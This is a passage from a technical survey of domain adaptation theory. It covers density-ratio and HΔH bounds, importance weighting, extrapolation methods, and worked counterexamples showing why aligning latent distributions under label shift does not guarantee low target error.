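| normal with means 0 and 0.05 | infinite | 0.0025 | infinite | 0.061 | 0.055 |
| uniform on [0, 1] and on [1, 2] | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite | 1.00 |

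Neither bound is always better. The chi-square bound remains useful when extreme ratios are rare, but it is loose when the ratio's maximum is low. Two of the pairs have a χ² of exactly 1 but allow different target errors, 0.10 and 0.20, because the variance of the ratio does not determine its tail.

Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy-Schwarz, connects the two bounds. For the zero-one loss and any q above 1,

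R_T ≤ β_q · R_S^(1 − 1/q), where β_q = (E_S[w^q])^(1/q).

As q grows, this bound approaches κ · R_S. At q = 2 it becomes √((1 + χ²) · R_S), which is never tighter than the chi-square bound above. The logarithm of β_q is a multiple of the Rényi divergence of order q, which belongs to a family of distances that includes KL as the limit at order 1. *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) uses this family for models that combine several source domains, and obtains guarantees for targets that are not mixtures of those domains.

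Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, apply the ratio to only part of the error. They study a predictor drawn at random from a learned distribution over predictors. Its error rate equals half the probability that two independent draws disagree, plus the probability that both are wrong. Disagreement requires no labels, so one can measure it directly on target inputs. Their bound is

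R_T ≤ ½ · (disagreement on T) + β_q · (probability on S that both are wrong)^(1 − 1/q) + η.

Suppose two draws disagree on 6% of the inputs in each domain and are both wrong on 3% of the source inputs. The source error is then 6%. If κ = 2, the simple bound is 12%, and the bound of Germain and colleagues, as q goes to infinity, is 3% + 2 × 3% = 9%.

The term η accounts for target inputs that never occur under S and is at most their total probability. If 5% of the target inputs lie outside the source support, the bound rises from 9% to at most 14%, so it does not require complete overlap. Germain and colleagues define their ratio over pairs of input and label, so the bound also covers concept shift, but estimating that ratio requires target labels. Under covariate shift, the ratio between input distributions is enough.

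### Weighting the source data

Someone who knows w can estimate the target risk instead of bounding it. Multiplying each source example's loss by its ratio and averaging gives an unbiased estimate of R_T under covariate shift. This is importance weighting, and Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, analyse how far the estimate can be off. For one predictor, chosen without reference to the m source examples, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ

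R_T ≤ weighted source error + 2κ · ln(1/δ) / (3m) + √(2(1 + χ²) · ln(1/δ) / m).

For the event whose probability rises from 0.005 to 0.1, where κ · R_S was vacuous, the two added terms come to 0.045 with 10,000 source examples and δ = 0.05. The divergence now affects only the sampling error, which shrinks as m grows.

When κ is infinite but χ² is finite, Cortes and colleagues still prove a guarantee, though it improves more slowly with m. For two normal distributions, χ² is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's. They ran simulations on both sides of this limit, using domains that each consisted of two normal clusters in the plane and shared one cluster centre. When the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, learning with weights succeeded. When it was 0.3 times the target's, the test error was still close to 50% with 5,000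 training points.

Weighting fails there because the source sample contains very few points from regions where the target is common, and those points get huge weights. If the source's standard deviation is 1 and the target's is 10, the most extreme of m points gets a weight of order m^0.99. A handful of examples then largely determines which predictor the algorithm selects.

In practice one must also estimate w. Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, study two ways to do so with neural networks. One of them looks for the function r that minimises

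E_S[r(x)²] − 2 · E_T[r(x)],

which needs only unlabelled inputs from both domains. The minimum is at r = w, because E_T[r] equals E_S[w · r] and the expression therefore differs from E_S[(r − w)²] only by a constant. Earlier analyses mostly assumed a bounded ratio. Xu and colleagues prove nearly optimal error rates for their estimators when the ratio has no upper limit, provided its tail is light enough.

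They also find that weighting may be unnecessary in such cases. Their example uses the source density e^(−x) and the target density x · e^(−x) from the table, whose ratio is x. A classifier with source error r has the highest target error if it errs on all x above ln(1/r). That error is r · (1 + ln(1/r)), which is 0.056 at r = 0.01. This bound approaches zero as r does, but more slowly by a logarithmic factor. Xu and colleagues prove comparable results for the squared error of regression estimates, and in their simulations an unweighted estimator could beat weighted ones even when the weights used the true ratio.

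This result applies to flexible estimators, which approach the true function wherever there are source data. A straight line fitted to a curve does not, so the best line depends on which part of the curve the data cover. Weighting the source data can make the line fit better on the part that matters under T.

### How encoding changes the ratio

An encoder can lower κ but can never raise it. Take any set B of latents, and let A be the set of inputs that the encoder maps into B. Then

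P_T(z in B) = P_T(x in A) ≤ κ · P_S(x in A) = κ · P_S(z in B),

so the latent distributions satisfy the same inequality. The ratio at a latent z is the source average of w(x) over the inputs that share z, and averaging cannot exceed the maximum. It cannot increase the variance either, so χ² also stays the same or falls. W1 offers no such assurance, since an encoder that stretches distances can increase it.

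A coarser encoder merges more inputs and so tends to improve overlap. It may even make an infinite κ finite, by placing target inputs that never occur under S at latents that do. The price may be latent concept shift, which adds the same last term as in the Wasserstein bound. For predictions between 0 and 1 under the absolute loss, the bound becomes

R_T ≤ κ_z · R_S + E_T|f_S(z) − f_T(z)|,

where κ_z is the largest ratio between the latent distributions.

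Among the X-ray films that the encoder merges at z₀, the healthy share rises from 10% in the source domain to 80% in the target domain, so the ratio κ is 8 for the original films. After merging, κ_z is 1. The head that predicts pneumonia has a source error of 0.1, so its bound is 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 on the original films and 1 × 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 on the latents, where 0.7 is the concept-shift term. The encoder has moved the whole effect of the shift from the ratio, which can be estimated from unlabelled films, to the concept-shift term, which requires labels to estimate.

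### Restricting the class of predictors

The density ratio considers every event, including events that no available predictor could single out. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider only the events that matter for a given class H of classifiers. For two classifiers h and h′ in H, let P_S(h ≠ h′) and P_T(h ≠ h′) be the probabilities that they disagree on an input from each domain. The HΔH-divergence is

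d_HΔH = 2 · the largest value of |P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′)| over all pairs in H.

The bound compares h with h*, the classifier in H that has the smallest combined error λ on the two domains:

1. On the target, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree, so R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h*) + P_T(h ≠ h*).
2. By the definition of the divergence, P_T(h ≠ h*) ≤ P_S(h ≠ h*) + ½ d_HΔH.
3. On the source, the two can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong, so P_S(h ≠ h*) ≤ R_S(h) + R_S(h*).

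Adding these up gives

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ.

The twelve interleaved points show how the bound depends on H. Let H consist of thresholds, which label points on one side of a cut 1 and points on the other side 0. Two thresholds with the same orientation disagree on an interval, and the probability of any interval differs between the domains by at most 1/6, so ½ d_HΔH is 1/6. (Thresholds with opposite orientations disagree on the complement of an interval, whose probability differs by the same amount.) If the target labels are all 0, the classifier that always predicts 0 is perfect in both domains, so λ is 0 and the bound is 1/6. If the target labels are all 1, the best threshold has a combined error of 5/6, and the bound for always predicting 0 is 0 + 1/6 + 5/6 = 1, which is its actual target error.

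A richer class H reduces λ but increases the divergence. Suppose H now contains every possible labelling of the twelve points. Then some classifier labels every point correctly, so λ is 0 whatever the target labels are. But H also contains two classifiers that disagree on exactly the six target points, which raises ½ d_HΔH to 1 and makes the bound vacuous, even if all the labels are 0.

The divergence for the largest possible class is the total variation. Tian (2024) gives a bound in lecture slides that uses total variation and replaces λ with the average difference between the two labelling functions. This bound holds for any class, but the total variation for the twelve points is 1, so the earlier bound could fall to 1/6 only because H was restricted to thresholds.

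The HΔH bound can be looser than the bound from the density ratio κ, even when the hypothesis class is small. For example, when S is uniform on [0, 1] and T is uniform on [0.5, 1], two threshold classifiers with cuts at 0 and 0.5 and the same orientation disagree on the lower half of [0, 1], which has probability 0.5 under S and 0 under T. With a source error of 0.05 and λ = 0, the HΔH bound is 0.55, while the density-ratio bound is 0.10.

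### Why neural networks make both terms hard to compute

For thresholds on a line, a short search finds the pair whose disagreement differs most between S and T, but for neural networks no practical search covers all pairs. Estimating the divergence from samples is a separate problem, because two networks large enough to fit arbitrary labels can disagree on every target example in the sample and on none of the source examples. The estimate of ½ d_HΔH is then 1, even if S and T are the same distribution.

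A correction for sample size does not solve this. The classical correction depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Breitholtz and Johansson quote a version that adds

√(4 · (d · ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ)) / m)

to the bound. With d = 10,000 and a million source examples, this term alone is 0.50. For common network types d grows faster than the number of weights, which often runs to millions.

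Averaging over predictors avoids the search over all pairs. An earlier bound by Germain's group uses the difference between the average disagreement of random predictors on S and on T, which can be estimated from samples. Its remaining term depends on the best target distribution over predictors, which is unknown, and this term changes as the model learns. The disagreement discrepancy also avoids searching over all pairs by keeping the trained model as one member of each pair, but it still requires a search for the other member.

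λ is harder still, because it also depends on target labels. Under covariate shift with overlap, importance weighting can estimate the target error of any fixed classifier, and the combined error of any one classifier is an upper limit on λ. But the same weights would also give an estimate of R_T(h) itself.

Breitholtz and Johansson compared 25 published bounds. Twenty-two contain a term that cannot be estimated even under covariate shift with overlap, and none of the original papers computed the value of its whole bound. Two of the other three, by Cortes and colleagues and by Germain and colleagues, use density ratios.

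### Predicting outside the training support

When target inputs lie outside the source support, κ is infinite and we cannot determine L_f from source data. We then need an assumption about the form of the true function to link the domains, and a flexible model does not provide that link by itself. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) cites a finding by Dong and Ma (2023) that two-layer networks can agree perfectly on one distribution and differ sharply on a wider one.

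**Additive functions.** Dong and Ma studied functions that are sums of separate contributions from different parts of the input. Let an input have two parts, a and b, each 0 or 1. The source contains (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) equally often, and the target contains only (1, 1). If the true function is additive, then

f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − f(0, 0),

so the source determines the answer at a combination it never contains. If the predictor is additive too, its errors obey the same equation. Its squared error at (1, 1) is then at most nine times its average squared error on the source.

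The general result requires the marginals to match, meaning that each part has the same, or nearly the same, distribution in both domains, while their combinations may differ. A short calculation for two parts shows how this helps. Write the predictor's error as c + u(a) + v(b), where u and v average zero, and let ρ be the largest correlation under S between any function of a and any function of b. The target risk under squared loss is at most c² + 2(E[u²] + E[v²]), and the source risk is at least c² + (1 − ρ)(E[u²] + E[v²]). Matching marginals make E[u²] and E[v²] the same in both domains, so

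R_T ≤ 2/(1 − ρ) · R_S.

With ρ = 0.5, the target risk is at most four times the source risk, even if κ is infinite. The bound becomes vacuous as ρ approaches 1. If the source contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the target contains only (0, 1) and (1, 0), the marginals match, but a predictor whose error is a − b is perfect on the source and off by 1 on every target input. The guarantee also fails if the parts interact. For example, the function a · b is 0 at all three combinations in the first example, so an additive model fitted to them predicts 0 at (1, 1), where the true value is 1.

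**Combinations of seen factors.** *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta et al., 2023) allows limited interactions. It rewrites a test input x as a training input x′, called the anchor, plus a difference Δ. A model trained on [0, 1] can treat 1.3 as 0.8 + 0.5, because it has seen the point 0.8 and pairs of points 0.5 apart, and only their combination is new. The predictor is a sum of p products, each multiplying a function of Δ by a function of x′.

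With a single product, the four-combination example becomes f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) · f(0, 1) / f(0, 0), which is reliable only if f(0, 0) is not close to zero. The general theorem has a matching condition: every one of the p directions must vary by at least σ² in the part of the training data where all combinations occur. If the true outputs are at most M in size, and a version of κ for combinations is finite, then under squared loss

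R_T ≤ κ² · (1 + 64 · M⁴/σ⁴) · R_S, provided that R_S ≤ σ²/(4κ).

When κ = 2 and M = σ = 1, the factor is 260, so a source risk of 0.001 guarantees only that the target risk is at most 0.26.

Exponentials satisfy the assumption with one product, because e^(x′ + Δ) = e^(x′) · e^Δ, and straight lines satisfy it with two. No finite number of products is enough for a function that equals z up to 1 and stays constant afterwards. This function is a straight line on [0, 1], so a model trained there would continue the line and be off by 0.5 on average over [1, 2]. The method also needs inputs that can be meaningfully subtracted. Netanyahu and colleagues assume that such a representation is available, so a poor encoder can invalidate the guarantee.

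Engression, the method of Shen and Meinshausen, uses random variation in the labels to learn about the region outside the training support. It assumes that noise is added to the input before the function g is applied, so Y = g(X + noise). Suppose that X lies in [0, 1] in training, g is strictly increasing, and the noise is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. At X = 1, the noise exceeds 0.3 one fifth of the time, so the 80th percentile of Y is g(1.3). This is also the median of Y at X = 1.3, a point outside the training range.

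When noise is added to X before g is applied, so that Y = g(X + noise), the responses carry information about g outside the training range. Ordinary regression discards this information because it fits only the mean or a single percentile of Y for each X, whereas engression fits the entire distribution. Shen and Meinshausen prove that engression can recover strictly monotone functions beyond the support without any Lipschitz condition, and that it can do so further out when there is more noise. If the noise is added after g instead, so that Y = g(X) + noise, the responses carry no such information, and in the quadratic models that they analyse, engression extrapolates in a straight line. Much of the theory covers only a single input variable.

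In *Progression*, Buriticá and Engelke (2024) cover many models with noise added after g. They transform X and Y to a common scale and assume that the median of Y becomes nearly linear in X at the edge of the data, as extreme-value theory predicts for a broad class of distributions. They prove that the relative error of their approximation vanishes on a range wider than the training data as the point where the linear form begins moves further into the tail. The method suits cases such as a temperature above the highest on record, but it does not cover a target domain where the relationship between X and Y is new. With several input variables, it also assumes that their effects are additive.

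*Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each image comes from two hidden variables, c and s. The variable c determines the label and stays within its training range, while s covers things like background or camera angle and may take values never seen in training. If a method can recover c from a target image, a classifier trained on c still works, whatever the value of κ for the full images.

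Kong and colleagues prove that c is recoverable from a single unlabelled target image in two situations. In the first, s affects only a limited set of pixels, as a background does, and can be any distance from the training data. In the second, s can affect every pixel, as a camera angle does, but it must stay near its training range, c must take finitely many values, and the images for different values of c must be clearly separate. Both results fail if s influences the label. For example, s could be an X-ray machine's colour scheme, but not a patient's age if age changes the probability of disease given everything else in the film.

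## Why matching the latent distributions does not guarantee low error

Most of these bounds add the source error, a distance between the latent distributions, and a term that depends on target labels, such as λ or the latent concept shift. Anyone with unlabelled target inputs can estimate the distance. This suggests a training method: choose the encoder and head that minimise

R_S + α · (distance between the latent distributions of S and T),

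where α sets how much the distance counts. This is domain-invariant training, or alignment. Shen and colleagues' critic network is one version. In a more common one, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), a second network called the discriminator learns to guess from a latent which domain it came from, and the encoder learns to make the guess fail.

An encoder that maps every input to the same latent aligns the domains perfectly, but the source error is large because the head cannot tell inputs apart. Even aligned latents and a low source error together may not guarantee a low target error. Johansson and colleagues point out that fixing an encoder leaves only the predictors that use its latents, and this smaller class can have a lower divergence between domains but never a lower λ. Training might therefore reduce the two measurable terms, source error and divergence, while increasing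 λ, which cannot be measured.

### A counterexample on a line

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show how bad this can get. In their example, the source inputs are uniform on [−1, 0] and the target inputs are uniform on [1, 2]. The correct label is 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 and 0 elsewhere. A predictor that uses this interval is right on both domains, so λ is 0. The encoder shifts each domain by one unit:

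z = x + 1 for x ≤ 0, and z = x − 1 for x > 0.

Both latent distributions are now uniform on [0, 1]. W1 is 0, the density ratio is 1 everywhere, and no discriminator can do better than chance. But the label 1 belongs to latents above 0.5 in the source domain and below 0.5 in the target domain. Whatever a head predicts at a given latent, it is wrong in exactly one of the two domains, so

R_S + R_T = 1 for every head.

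A head with a source error of 0.1 has a target error of 0.9, and improving its fit to the source raises the target error.

The encoder has merged each source input with a target input that has the opposite label. For instance, −0.2 and 1.8 both become 0.8. The same mechanism turned covariate shift into concept shift for the pneumonia films, but this case is the extreme. The latent concept shift is 1, and λ has risen from 0 to 1. For a head that fits the source perfectly, the bound is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, which equals the actual target error.

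A different encoder, z = |x − 0.5|, maps both domains to the uniform distribution on [0.5, 1.5], and in both domains the label is 1 when z is below 1. A head that thresholds z at 1 therefore makes no errors in either domain. Both encoders bring the training objective to zero, but the target error is 1 with the earlier encoder and 0 with this one.

### Choosing between two features

In an example by Johansson and colleagues, the harmful encoder is no more complicated than the good one. Each input is a point in a square, with horizontal and vertical coordinates between −1 and 1. The source inputs fill the upper left and lower right quadrants evenly, and the target inputs fill the other two. The label is 1 in the upper half of the square. The encoder must keep one coordinate and drop the other.

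Each coordinate alone is uniform on [−1, 1] in both domains, so both encoders align the domains perfectly. The two coordinates of a source input always have opposite signs. A head can therefore predict the source labels without error from the vertical coordinate, by choosing 1 when it is positive, or from the horizontal coordinate, by choosing 1 when it is negative. The two coordinates of a target input have the same sign, and there the head that uses the vertical coordinate is still always right, while the head that uses the horizontal coordinate is always wrong.

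Johansson and colleagues stress that this problem satisfies a very favourable assumption, that some encoder both aligns the domains and determines the label in each. This does not guarantee low error, because a learner cannot identify that encoder from the source labels and unlabelled target inputs. The horizontal coordinate is an extreme case of a spurious feature, like the hospital in Zech's networks.

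These examples show failures that the measurable terms do not rule out, but they do not show how often such failures happen. Johansson and colleagues cite results on a standard test in which a model learns from plain handwritten digits (MNIST) and then classifies digits laid over colour photographs (MNIST-M). The two sets of images do not overlap. Models trained only on the plain digits reached more than 55% accuracy on MNIST-M, methods that also used unlabelled target images reached more than 80%, and training on labelled target images gave more than 95%. A shared representation evidently existed, and the methods using unlabelled images came fairly close to it.

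### Overlap instead of equality

Low target error also does not require the latent distributions to match. Suppose the source latents are uniform on [0, 1] and the target latents are uniform on [0.5, 1]. The total variation is 0.5, so domain-invariant training would adjust the encoder to reduce it. But S covers T, so if the labelling rule is the same in both domains, the density-ratio argument already limits the target error to at most twice the source error.

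Johansson and colleagues therefore propose a bound that counts only missing support. They choose a density threshold ε and look for latents where the source density is below ε and no higher than the target density. The support term is the probability of this region under T minus its probability under S. If M is the largest possible loss, then

R_T ≤ E_S[w_ε(z) · loss] + M · (support term) + η.

The weight w_ε is the density ratio where the source density is at least ε, and 1 elsewhere. With ε = 0.5, the support term is 0 for the latents above, and the bound reduces to importance weighting. If the target latents were uniform on [0.5, 1.5], half of them would lie outside the source support, so the support term would be 0.5.

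Distances between whole distributions can rank problems in the wrong order. Johansson and colleagues compare a pair of domains in which S covers T with a pair in which part of T lies outside S. The maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel-based distance that many alignment methods minimise, was smaller for the second pair, whereas the support term at ε = 0.2 was larger, at 0.33 compared with 0 for the first.

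The last term, η, is the loss added when the encoder merges inputs. It equals the head's average loss at target latents under the true target labels, minus what that loss would be if the labels there followed P_S(y | z). Estimating η requires target labels. Under covariate shift, η is zero if the encoder is invertible.

An invertible encoder, however, cannot create overlap. On Zhao's line, where S and T are disjoint, it leaves the support term at 1, so the bound is vacuous. The encoder that shifts each domain by one unit lowers the support term to 0 but raises η to 1 for a head with no source error. The encoder |x − 0.5| also merges inputs, but only those with the same label, so both terms are 0. When the inputs do not overlap, an encoder must therefore merge some of them to make this bound informative, and whether the merging does harm depends on their labels.

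Johansson and colleagues conjecture that, under suitable smoothness assumptions, η is larger for encoders that are further from invertible. They see this as a justification for methods that also train a network to reconstruct the input from the latent. Training for reconstruction discourages the encoder from merging inputs, even when merging them would be useful.

### Lost information, concept shift and the head

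The logarithmic loss gives a more detailed account of the same problem. For a deterministic encoder, the upper limit that Federici and colleagues give for the test error becomes an equality:

log loss on T − H_T(y | x) = I_T(x; y | z) + E_T[KL(P_T(y | z) ‖ h(z))].

H_T(y | x) is the uncertainty about the label that remains when the whole input is known. The mutual information I_T(x; y | z) is the information about the label that the input adds once z is known, so it measures how much of that information the encoder has lost. The KL term measures how far the head's probabilities are from the correct ones at each latent.

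The films merged at z₀, with pneumonia shares of 0.9 in the source domain and 0.2 in the target domain, give a numerical case. Each film determines its label, so H(y | x) is 0, and a head fitted to the source predicts 0.9. In nats, the unit for natural logarithms, the losses are:

| Part of the log loss at z₀ | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| information lost by the encoder | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| misfit of the head | 0 | 1.36 |
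| total | 0.33 | 1.86 |

Refitting the head with target labels would remove 1.36 of the 1.86 nats.

Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, extend this identity to models that deliberately limit how much information the latent carries. In their setting, an encoder produces a representation u, and a compressor turns u into a noisier latent z. The excess log loss in any domain is then exactly

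I(x; y | u) + I(u; y | z) + E[KL(P(y | z) ‖ h(z))],

which are the losses from the encoder, the compressor and the head. Latent concept shift has no term of its own and forms part of the head's misfit. One more step separates it:

E_T[KL(P_T(y | z) ‖ h(z))] = E_T[KL(P_T(y | z) ‖ P_S(y | z))] + E_T[log P_S(y | z) − log h(y | z)].

The KL divergence on the right is the latent concept shift. The difference of logarithms, averaged over target examples, measures how the head departs from the source probabilities, and it can be negative. If the head at z₀ predicts 0.7 instead of 0.9, the concept shift is still 1.36, but the averaged difference is −0.83. The source loss rises from 0.33 to 0.44 and the target loss falls from 1.86 to 1.03. A worse fit to the source can therefore reduce the target error if it moves the head's predictions closer to the target probabilities.

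Tavakoli and Bose prove that, under covariate shift with overlap, the encoder loses at most κ times as much information on the target as on the source. Their proof gives the same limit for the sum of the encoder's target loss and the latent concept shift. For the films at z₀, κ is 8 and the limit is 8 × 0.325 = 2.6 nats, compared with an actual sum of 1.86. In Zhao's example κ is infinite, so there is no such limit.

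They also calculate how much the average log loss increases when several domains, all with labels, share one head. Even the best shared head has a loss I(y; domain | z) higher than that of separate heads. For equal numbers of source and target films at z₀, the difference is 0.28 nats per film. More labelled data would not reduce it unless the encoder also changed.

### Similar outputs with dissimilar latents

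One could also check an encoder by comparing it with a reference model known to work on the target. If the two models gave almost the same output probabilities on the source, one might hope that their latents were also almost the same. The encoder error e in the Lipschitz bound would then be small, at least on the source.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that this need not be true. They study models that give each label y a vector g(y) with as many numbers, M, as the latent φ(x), and predict

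P(y | x) = exp(φ(x) · g(y)) ÷ Σ exp(φ(x) · g(y′)), with the sum over all labels y′.

This class includes softmax classifiers and language models that predict the next token. If two such models have identical output probabilities, and one model's latents and label vectors span the whole latent space, earlier theorems guarantee that one model's latents are a linear transformation of the other's. This transformation is harmless because the label vectors can compensate for it.

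Nielsen and colleagues show that two models can give nearly identical probabilities even when their latents are far from being linear transformations of each other. They construct two models in which the latents form one cluster per label, and each label's vector points towards its cluster. Both models have the same clusters, but in a different order around the origin. When the label vectors are long, both models give almost all the probability to the same label, so the order of the clusters barely affects the probabilities. In their simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between the models from 0.89 to 0.0001. The latents did not move, and their average canonical correlation stayed at about 0.001, whereas it would be 1 if the latents were related by a linear transformation.

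KL divergence fails here because it gives very little weight to unlikely labels. If one model gives a label a probability of 10⁻⁶ and another gives it 10⁻⁹, the difference adds almost nothing to the KL divergence, but the log-probabilities differ by 6.9. Nielsen and colleagues define a log-likelihood variance distance, which rescales each model's log-probabilities by how much they vary, then measures how much the differences between the models vary across inputs and across labels. They prove that the dissimilarity of the latents after suitable linear transformations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2M times this distance, under some conditions on how varied the labels and inputs are.

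For a latent with M = 15 numbers, the bound is informative only if the distance is below 0.033. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with M = 2 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Two training runs ended with almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the truck cluster lay between cars and ships in one model and between cars and horses in the other. The distance between the two models was about 1.55, so the bound was 6.2, which is vacuous. The KL divergence between them was also large, about 1.1, so this example shows that clusters can be reordered, but not what happens as the KL divergence approaches zero. In simpler simulated tasks, wider networks had closer outputs and more similar latents.

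All these comparisons use a single data distribution, so they do not measure what happens under shift. But they show that equal performance on the source, or even nearly equal probabilities, does not establish that an encoder is close to a reference encoder.

### Unequal label frequencies

In both alignment counterexamples, half of the inputs are positive in each domain. When the share of positives differs between domains, perfect alignment always causes errors, however the encoder achieves it. Zhao and colleagues prove this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the average of the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. They give it a maximum of 1, which corresponds to base-2 logarithms. Its square root is a distance, d. Let d_Y be the distance between the label distributions of S and T, and d_Z the distance between their latent distributions.

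1. Applying the same head in both domains cannot increase the distance, so the distributions of predictions are at most d_Z apart.
2. Within each domain, the distance between the distributions of labels and predictions is at most the square root of the error rate.
3. Going from the source labels to the source predictions, then to the target predictions and the target labels, gives d_Y ≤ √R_S + d_Z + √R_T.

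Since (√a + √b)² is at most 2(a + b), it follows that

R_S + R_T ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)², provided that d_Y ≥ d_Z.

Suppose 50% of the source inputs and 90% of the target inputs are positive. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two label distributions is 0.147, so if the latents are perfectly aligned, the source and target errors must add up to at least 0.073. If the source error is zero, step 3 alone gives a target error of at least 0.147. Using a separate encoder for each domain does not help, because the proof depends only on the latents and the shared head.

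When the latents are exactly aligned, counting predictions gives a stronger result, because the head must predict "positive" equally often in both domains. If it does so for a share p of the inputs, its source error is at least |p − 0.5| and its target error is at least |0.9 − p|, so the two add up to at least 0.4. For the X-rays, where 34.2% of films are positive at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH, the same calculation gives a combined error of at least 0.33. A model that calls every film healthy has a combined error of 0.354, so a perfectly aligned model could improve on it by at most 0.024.

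Both lower bounds can be 0 even when the error is large. In Zhao's counterexample, they are 0 because the two domains have the same label frequencies, but the source and target errors add up to 1.

Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on four transfers between digit image datasets with different digit frequencies. Target accuracy rose quickly, peaked within ten iterations and then declined gradually, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. The decline fits the theory, though overtraining or an unstable discriminator could produce similar curves.

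Johansson and colleagues varied the class frequencies directly by removing more and more digit classes from the target. When the source and target were both plain digits, the source still covered the target, so training on the source alone should have been enough. DANN's target error nevertheless rose steadily as they removed classes. With digits on photographs as the target, DANN helped when few classes were missing but eventually did no better than training on the source alone.

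They then froze DANN's encoder and refitted the head with target labels. The refitted model was almost as accurate as one trained entirely on labelled target data. The encoder had therefore kept most of the information about the label, and the target error came mainly from a head that did not fit the target latents.

### Matching each class separately

Defenders of alignment reply that the method should match the latents within each class. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, say that an encoder satisfies generalized label shift (GLS) if

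P_S(z | y) = P_T(z | y) for every label y.

Generalized label shift (GLS) requires each class to have the same latent distribution in both domains. Unlike ordinary label shift, it does not require this of the inputs, so the inputs of a class may look completely different in the two domains. Label frequencies may also differ. The output of a perfect classifier always satisfies GLS, but matching the overall latent distributions rules out such a classifier when label frequencies differ.

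The guarantee follows quickly. Under GLS, a head makes errors on each class at the same rate in both domains, and only the frequencies of the classes change. The error in either domain is an average of the class error rates, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and

R_S + R_T ≤ 2 · (largest class error rate on the source).

Suppose a head misclassifies 10% of the positives and 2% of the negatives. If 50% of source examples and 90% of target examples are positive, the source error is 6% and the target error is 9.2%. The two errors sum to 15.2%, which is within the limit of 20%.

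Without target labels, nobody can match the classes directly. Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead estimate how much more common each class is in the target. Let w₁ and w₀ be the target frequency of the positive and negative class divided by the source frequency. In the example, 45% of the source inputs are positives that the head flags and 1% are negatives that it flags, and it flags 81.2% of the target inputs. The other inputs give a second equation:

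0.45 w₁ + 0.01 w₀ = 0.812
0.05 w₁ + 0.49 w₀ = 0.188

The solution is w₁ = 1.8 and w₀ = 0.2, which raises the share of positives from 50% to 90%. With many classes and limited data, solving the equations exactly is unstable, so the method uses the best-fitting non-negative weights that give valid frequencies. The encoder then learns to match the target latents to the reweighted source latents. Tachet des Combes and colleagues added this reweighting to three alignment algorithms and report better results than the originals, with the largest gains where the label frequencies differed most.

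The reasoning is partly circular, since the equations for the weights are valid only if generalized label shift holds. Even correct weights do not guarantee low target error. In Zhao's counterexample, a head with no source error predicts 50% positives in both domains, so the method correctly finds weights of 1. The reweighted latent distributions match exactly, but the positive class occupies opposite halves of the latent space in the two domains, so the head's target error is 1.

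Tachet des Combes and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the latent space can be divided into one region per class, with every input from either domain mapped to the region of its own class. Under this clustering assumption, reweighted matching implies GLS. But a head that predicts the class from the region would then be perfect on both domains, so the assumption amounts to λ being zero for the latents. The paper also proves a version for imperfect clusters, in which the remaining mismatch between classes depends on the target error. Neither version lets anyone verify GLS from unlabelled target data.

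Whether matching by class is appropriate also depends on how the data are generated. Federici and colleagues tested several criteria on coloured digits, using labelled data from several training environments. Colour predicted the label well in training but misled the model at test time. In one variant, the environment changed how common each label was, while the digits for a given label stayed the same. Matching the latents within each class was the only criterion that minimised the head's test error without discarding everything in the image. In another variant, the environment changed how common each digit was, and the label depended on the digit. Matching within classes failed in this variant, and the successful criterion was making P(y | z) the same in every environment.

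These results come from optimising the criteria directly, which is possible because colour and digit summarise each image. A neural network trained with a discriminator to match the latent distributions within each class did much worse than direct optimisation, even in the favourable variant. Federici and colleagues attribute this to unstable adversarial training.

Some methods try to match the latents both within classes and overall. Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, show that the two aims conflict when label frequencies differ. With two classes that each have the same latent distribution in both domains, the overall distributions differ by

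P_S(z) − P_T(z) = (0.5 − 0.9) · (P(z | y = 1) − P(z | y = 0)).

This is zero everywhere only if positives and negatives have the same latent distribution, in which case z carries no information about the label. For more than two classes, Luo and Ren prove the conflict assuming that no class's latent distribution is a linear combination of the others.

They criticize alignment without a correction for label frequencies and defend GLS methods that include one. The head needs this correction even if each class has the same latent distribution in both domains, because a change in label frequencies shifts the label odds at every latent, just as ordinary label shift does at every input.

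## When the learned prior is wrong

The label frequencies that a head absorbs from the source data act as a simple prior over labels. Other models learn a prior over a continuous hidden variable z, or over whole tasks, and combine it with each observation x by Bayes' rule:

P(z | x) = P(z) · P(x | z) ÷ P(x).

P(z) is the prior and P(z | x) is the posterior. P(x | z) is the likelihood, and P(x), called the evidence, is the average likelihood under the prior. If the likelihood is correct in both domains and only the prior is wrong, the prediction error depends on how informative the observation x is about z.

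### A Gaussian example

Let the target latents follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1, written N(2, 1), while the learned prior is N(0, 1). The observation x is z plus normal noise with variance v. The posterior mean is then a weighted average of the prior mean, with weight v/(v + 1), and the observation, with weight 1/(v + 1). Because the learned prior has mean 0 instead of 2, its posterior mean is too low by

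2v/(v + 1),

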